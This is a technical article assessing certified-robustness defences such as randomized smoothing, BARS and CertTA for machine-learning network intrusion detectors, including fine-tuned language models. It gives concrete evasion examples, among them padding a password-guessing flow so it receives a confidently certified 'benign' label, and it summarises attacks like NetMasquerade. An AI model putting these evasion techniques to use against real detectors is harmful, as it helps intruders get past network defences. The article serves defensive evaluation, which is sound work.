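The PGD attack with the Euclidean budget may have been weak. Each of its 20 steps could cover 0.75 of a total budget of 1.0, so it could easily jump past a successful change. These results measure empirical robustness, so bracketing the worst case would also require certified accuracy on the same botnet flows for each of the three budgets.

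Wang and colleagues also used BARS to retrain a detector so that it would be harder to evade. Retraining reduced the success rate of their gradient-based attack from 100% to 40%, and that of their attack using a generative network from 100% to 85%.

These percentages describe an empirical defence, even though BARS is a certification method, because they measure how often two particular attacks fool the new base classifier produced by retraining. By contrast, if a valid certificate had covered these altered flows, the smoothed classifier would have resisted both attacks on every certified flow, apart from rare sampling errors. The difference between 40% and 85% also shows how much an empirical result depends on the choice of attack. Testing only the gradient attack would have made the retrained detector seem much safer than it was.

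NetMasquerade, the attack in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025), tests BARS with changes to real packets. It first trains a language-type model on harmless traffic to learn normal sequences. A reinforcement-learning agent then uses this model to alter delays and insert packets, in at most ten steps per flow. The agent learns only whether the detector caught each attempt, and usually needs 1,000 to 2,000 attempts.

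Without a defence, an average of 98.8% of malicious flows got past Whisper and 97.8% got past a recurrent neural network. These rates include any flows that the detectors would have missed anyway. Evasion remained high on all eight datasets when BARS was added to both detectors.

This is consistent with the certificates, because a few inserted packets can change a flow's features a lot, and these flows ended up outside the certified regions. On some datasets, BARS even made it easier for this attack to evade detection, probably because the noise reduced the detector's accuracy. Its certificates for small changes were still valid on those datasets.

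### What "certified" means for an altered flow

CertTA came out well ahead of plain smoothing, BARS and RS-Del in a comparison that partly used flows already altered by three attacks, Blanket, Amoeba and Prism. Yan and colleagues trained the attacks, saved the altered flows, and then measured each method's certified accuracy on them. The results are averages over traffic classes, weighted equally.

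Here the certificate has a narrower meaning than usual. Let $x$ be the original flow and $x'$ the altered one. The method computes a region around $x'$ and proves that every flow in it gets the same label as $x'$. If that label is correct, we observe that this one attack failed, and the certificate shows that further changes to $x'$ within the region would fail too. It does not guarantee the label of $x$ unless the region contains $x$.

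It also doesn't cover other ways of altering $x$. If the distance is symmetric and $x'$ lies at a distance $d$ from $x$, the certificate around $x'$ is guaranteed to cover every change to $x$ of length up to $\varepsilon$ only if its radius is at least $d+\varepsilon$. Suppose the password guesser pads every outgoing packet by 100 bytes, which moves the flow by 0.53, and the smoothed classifier still classifies it as an attack with a radius of 0.40. The padded flow counts towards certified accuracy at 0.40, but the original flow lies outside the certified region, and a different change of the same length might have succeeded.

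Certified accuracy on altered flows is at most the accuracy under the attack that produced them, but it can exceed the worst-case accuracy around the original flows. Like an empirical result, it depends on the choice of attack.

The order of the steps in the published code suggests that all four defended models receive the same saved attack flows. If so, none of them faced an attack trained against it. A fairer comparison would train each attack separately against each smoothed model. It would also apply the same requirement to all four methods, such as that the region contain the original flow, because RS-Del's radius counts edits while plain smoothing's radius is a Euclidean distance.

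### When a certified defence is the better choice

Certified accuracy is not directly comparable with another model's accuracy under attack. A certified 69% is a lower bound, while AMDS's 94.4% is an upper bound, and the two figures concern different changes to the input. A fair comparison runs the same attacks against both models. The certified model then also has a guaranteed minimum accuracy, which holds against any future attack within the stated limits. The value of this guarantee depends on three assumptions.

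Some real attacks probably fall inside the certified region. When NetGuise worked packet by packet, it added 3.02% to the bandwidth on one dataset. In a hypothetical window of 30 packets averaging 500 bytes, that is about 450 bytes of padding. Spread evenly, the padding has a Euclidean length of 82 bytes, which is within the 233-byte radius of a Gaussian certificate with $\sigma$ = 100 bytes and $p_A$ = 0.99. If it all goes on one packet, the length is 450 bytes and the certificate doesn't cover it.

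But these are the changes that worked against classifiers without certificates. An attacker who fails with small changes can try larger ones, so a region that contains today's attacks may not contain later ones. The certificate sets a minimum on how much an attacker must change the traffic to evade the classifier. For the password guesser, that minimum is small. The joint bound from the previous section covers at most six dummy packets, and seven dummies of 500 bytes would add only 9% to the flow's 38,000 bytes. Seven dummies might not fool the classifier, but the bound doesn't rule it out.

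Outside the certified region, an operator has only empirical evidence, and a defence trained on large changes may do better than one smoothed against small ones. The NetMasquerade paper recommends adversarial training with altered packets instead of altered feature vectors. This training has no size limit, so it can include large numbers of dummy packets and delays of several seconds. The paper also suggests certificates that hold up to a set number of inserted packets, which random deletion provides.

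The loss of clean accuracy is acceptable. On CIC-IDS-2018, the language models' clean accuracy fell from about 84% before noisy fine-tuning to 79–82% after fine-tuning and smoothing at $\sigma = 0.25$, and to 74–78% at $\sigma = 1$. Yan and colleagues report very small losses for CertTA. What counts as small depends on the network. If a network carries a million harmless flows a day, each additional percentage point of false alarms means 10,000 more alerts a day.

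Empirical defences can also reduce clean accuracy. AMDS lowered it by two points, but adversarial training raised it from 98.3% to 99.3% in the same tests. Where attacks are rare and false alarms are a serious problem, an adversarially trained model may be the better choice even though its worst-case accuracy is unknown. A certified model may be better for protecting a few important machines, where an operator may accept many more alerts in exchange for a guarantee.

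**The operator runs the smoothed classifier.** This is slow for large models. In the language-model experiments, certifying between 120 and 168 flows at three noise levels took one or two hours on a single graphics processor, or between 7 and 20 seconds per certificate. AMDS needs about 0.2 milliseconds per flow. Smoothing is considerably faster with smaller classifiers, but every flow still needs many runs instead of one.

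An operator who runs only the base classifier has an empirical defence. It may be a good one, since training on noise can help even without the vote, but the evidence must come from attacks on the base classifier itself, like those Wang and colleagues ran on their retrained detector. In that setting, training on noise has no advantage in principle over training on real attacks, which at least exposes the model to changes that an intruder would make.

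## Using certificates on live traffic

An operator who runs the smoothed classifier can also compute a certified radius for each flow as it arrives. A radius computed in advance for a known attack shows which changes cannot hide it, but a radius for an arriving flow shows only that flows within that distance get the same label. A flow labelled "benign" with a radius of 0.80 may be harmless, or it may be an attack that the intruder has already shifted by more than 0.80 from its original form.

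### Large radii for wrong labels

Suppose the base classifier uses only the average size of outgoing packets, and outputs "attack" below 800 bytes and "benign" above. The operator smooths the 100 packet sizes using 10,000 noisy copies with $\sigma = 0.25$. The noise moves the average of the 60 outgoing packets by about 47 bytes. The password guesser's average is 500 bytes, so practically every copy gets the label "attack", and the radius reaches its cap of 0.80.

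The intruder then pads every outgoing packet by 600 bytes. The average rises to 1,100 bytes, as far above the threshold as it was below it before. Almost every copy now gets the label "benign", again with a radius of 0.80. Both certificates are correct, because the padding moved the flow by 3.18, far more than either radius. The padding nearly doubled the bytes in the flow, but all 20 login attempts still work.

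Wrong labels can also get certificates when there is no attacker. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* reports a test in which LLaMA3-8B, fine-tuned on noisy flows from one dataset, classified three kinds of traffic from another. The model never abstained, so every flow received a positive radius, but only a third of the labels were correct, the same accuracy as giving every flow the same label. An operator who moved a classifier to a new network could see a certificate on every flow and not notice that the classifier had stopped working.

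The paper *Position* (2025) argues that research on certified robustness is not aligned with security and may even harm it. One risk it lists is that users may misunderstand what "guaranteed" robustness means. An alert screen showing "benign, certified radius 0.80" would invite this misunderstanding.

### Small radii as a warning

Wang and colleagues propose treating a small radius as a sign of evasion. An attack that aims only to change the label may stop just past the decision boundary, where the vote is close and the radius is therefore small. Their own explanation is that BARS fits its noise to clean, harmless flows, whose distribution differs from that of disguised attacks.

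A test of this idea on ACID used botnet flows altered with a version of Blanket until ACID labelled them "benign". The attack could change each feature by up to 0.4. For each smoothing method, a threshold was chosen in advance from the radii of harmless flows, and any flow with a radius below it was flagged.

| Method | Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain smoothing | 0.17 | 0.686 | 0.838 | 0.754 |
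| BARS-L | 0.20 | 0.982 | 0.918 | 0.949 |
| BARS-G | 0.15 | 0.946 | 1.000 | 0.972 |

BARS-G detected every disguised flow. The flaw in Theorem 2 means its radius isn't a valid guarantee, but a warning only requires a score that separates disguised flows from other flows, and the radius did that. The warning is therefore an empirical defence, like any other detector.

Precision also depends on how common attacks are. The ACID test data contain 13,249 harmless flows and 5,646 botnet flows. If Wang and colleagues used all these flows, the precision figures imply that BARS-G flagged about 2.5% of harmless flows, BARS-L 0.7% and plain smoothing 16%. On a network where one flow in 10,000 is a disguised attack, a 2.5% false-alarm rate would produce about 250 false warnings for every real one.

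The more serious limitation is that the attack targeted the label and not the radius. With plain smoothing, the radius depends only on the vote, so requiring a minimum radius only means requiring a larger majority. At $\sigma = 0.25$, for example, a threshold of 0.17 requires the lower bound on the vote to be at least 75%. An attacker who knows about the warning can keep altering the flow until the majority is large enough, as the intruder with 600 bytes of padding did.

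In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues showed in 2026 that an attacker who knows the model and its noise level can alter a photograph so that a certified classifier gives it a wrong label with a large radius, often at least as large as the original's. The certificate is still valid, because the neighbouring images get the same wrong label. Vo and colleagues conclude that people should be cautious about treating a large radius as a sign that the label is correct.

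The experiments didn't include network traffic. An attacker on a network has to keep the connection working but doesn't need to hide the changes from a human eye, so large changes may be easier to make. A large certified radius is not a reason to trust a flow, though a small one can still expose attackers who don't know about the check.

Requiring a minimum certified radius provides one modest guarantee. Suppose the classifier labels the original attack "malicious" with a certified radius of $r$, and the operator accepts a "benign" label only if its radius, certified with the same noise, is at least $\tau$. The two certified regions can't overlap because their labels differ, so the intruder has to move the flow by at least $r+\tau$ to have it accepted as benign. If $r$ is 0.80 and $\tau$ is 0.17, the minimum change rises from 0.80 to 0.97.

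### Pairing CertTA with an anomaly detector

Yan and colleagues deal with large changes by adding an anomaly detector, which learns what normal traffic looks like and flags whatever differs from it. They describe the result as a "fundamental dilemma" for the attacker, because a change small enough to stay inside CertTA's certified region doesn't alter the classifier's label, and a change large enough to leave the region is more likely to look abnormal.

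The code archive *USENIX Security'25 CertTA* contains three detectors that need no labelled attacks. Two are the unsupervised versions of Kitsune and Whisper, and the third uses k-means, a standard method for grouping similar data points. To test a detector combined with the certified classifier, Yan and colleagues altered flows at several intensities with Blanket, Amoeba and Prism. They compared the combination with an uncertified classifier, the detector alone and the certified classifier alone, and report that it had a "consistently high Defense Success Rate" at every intensity. Because a detector that flagged everything would stop every attack, that rate means little without the false-alarm rate on clean traffic, which they measure separately.

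An attacker evades both defences by finding a flow that still carries out the attack but that the smoothed classifier mislabels and the detector doesn't flag. To rule this out, the operator would have to show that the detector flags every working attack flow that lies outside the certified region and is mislabelled by the classifier. CertTA's certificate can't establish this, because it covers only the classifier.

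Seven dummy packets in the password guesser's flow might fall into this gap. The simple joint bound, which is not CertTA's own, doesn't cover them, and the detector might not flag them because ordinary flows probably vary in size by much more than seven packets. The attacker would still have to fool the classifier.

The dilemma also assumes that larger changes make traffic look less normal, but an attacker who imitates normal traffic can use larger changes to make it look more normal. NetMasquerade does this, and it got nearly all malicious flows past Whisper. Those flows didn't also have to fool a certified classifier, so the result isn't evidence that the pairing fails, but it suggests testing the pairing against an attack trained to beat both parts at once. In the published demonstration of the pairing, the altered flows were generated before the detector was trained, so the attacks can't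 have adapted to it.

### Running time

Wang and colleagues timed several methods on one graphics processor. Kitsune scores every packet separately, so its batch consists of packets. The smoothing methods used 10,000 noisy copies of each input.

| Method | Kitsune, Mirai dataset (1,000 packets) | CADE, benign (10,000 flows) | ACID, benign (10,000 flows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain smoothing | 13.2 s | 5.3 s | 29.7 s |
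| BARS-L | 13.8 s | 5.8 s | 29.9 s |
| BARS-G | 20.2 s | 10.9 s | 34.8 s |
| CROWN-IBP | 194 s | 59 s | – |
| β-CROWN | 10,055 s | 1,480 s | – |
| α-CROWN | 14,122 s | 5,792 s | – |

BARS-L takes barely longer than plain smoothing, because it only multiplies the noise by fixed weights. The two exact verifiers, α-CROWN and β-CROWN, are hundreds of times slower on most of these tests. But Wang and colleagues ran each verifier 100 times, at different limits, to find the largest change it could certify. An operator who cares about only one limit needs one run. For CADE, that would take about 0.6 seconds with CROWN-IBP, which is faster than smoothing, and about 58 seconds with α-CROWN.

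Suppose a busy link carries 10,000 new flows a second, with 100 packets each. Certifying all of them with BARS-L would take about 30 graphics processors for ACID and nearly 14,000 for Kitsune, which would have to certify a million packets a second.

Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing needs 220 language-model calls per flow, 20 to choose the label and 200 to estimate the vote. A link carrying 10,000 flows a second would therefore require 2.2 million calls a second. Each certificate takes 7 to 20 seconds, so keeping up would require between 70,000 and 200,000 processors. The paper says the number of calls rules out real-time use and leaves offline certification to future work.

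Using 1,000 copies instead of 10,000 would save time, but it reduced BARS-G's mean radius for ACID's benign flows from 0.484 to 0.313.

### Certifying offline or certifying a sample

To get the most useful guarantee, the operator can certify known attacks offline, with as many copies as necessary. The live system then only has to find each arriving flow's smoothed label, which takes far fewer copies than computing a radius. However, the live vote needs a safety margin to avoid abstentions near the edge of the certified region.

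The margin is easy to calculate for Gaussian noise. With two labels, 100 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, the live system returns a label if at least 67 copies agree. If each copy has an 80% chance of getting the right label, this happens more than 99.9% of the time. For a flow with an offline radius of $R$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, the chance stays at 80% or more for every change with

$$\|\delta\|_2 \le R - \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.8) \approx R - 0.21.$$

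An offline radius of 0.80 thus protects the live system up to a distance of 0.59. That covers the password guesser's 100 bytes of padding on every outgoing packet (a distance of 0.53). If running time falls in proportion to the number of copies, one processor could label more than 30,000 ACID flows a second. Language models would still be too slow, because each flow would need 100 calls, only about half as many as before.

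Offline certificates apply only to attacks in the test set. The share of those attacks that can be certified is only an estimate of the share for similar attacks on the live network. The operator also has to repeat the certification whenever the model, the noise or the software that computes the features changes.

Certifying a random sample of live flows helps to monitor the classifier. A sudden fall in the typical certified radius could mean that the traffic has changed and the model needs retraining. But sampling is a poor way to find intruders, because if one flow in 10,000 is malicious, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no malicious flows about 90% of the time. An operator with limited computing power could instead certify all the traffic to a few important machines, such as the login server.

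### Handling abstentions

The live system still has to handle flows on which no label wins a clear majority. If a network carries a million flows a day, 100 of them malicious, and the classifier abstains on 8% of both kinds, it leaves 80,000 flows a day unlabeled, 8 of them malicious. Smoothed LLaMA3 abstained at that rate on CIC-IDS-2018, but three-quarters of the test flows were attacks, so an operator would need to measure the rate on ordinary traffic.

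The system would abstain on 80,000 flows a day, including about 8 malicious ones. Blocking them all would interrupt almost 80,000 harmless connections, and reviewing each for one minute would take an analyst more than 1,300 hours. Letting them all through would admit the 8 malicious flows, and more if intruders deliberately caused abstentions. Even if all 100 malicious flows ended in abstention, only about one abstention in 800 would be malicious.

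A better policy is to handle these flows in stages, and the system can first draw more copies. In the language-model tests, increasing the number from 200 to 1,000 reduced abstentions from 23.1% to 17.5% for Qwen3 on CIC-IDS-2018 and from 9.2% to 4.2% for LLaMA3 on HIKARI-2021. It made little or no difference in the other four cases, where abstentions were mostly due to a divided vote rather than too few copies.

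The remaining flows can go to another detector or trigger a response that causes harmless users little inconvenience. For example, a login page could slow down repeated attempts or ask for a second proof of identity, which would hinder a password guesser whatever the flow's label.

The operator can also count abstentions by source. If the classifier abstains independently on 8% of a harmless user's flows, the chance of 10 or more abstentions in 20 flows is about one in a million. In practice, flows from the same source resemble each other, so an unusual but harmless program could cause repeated abstentions too. A high count is therefore a good reason to investigate the source but not to block it automatically.
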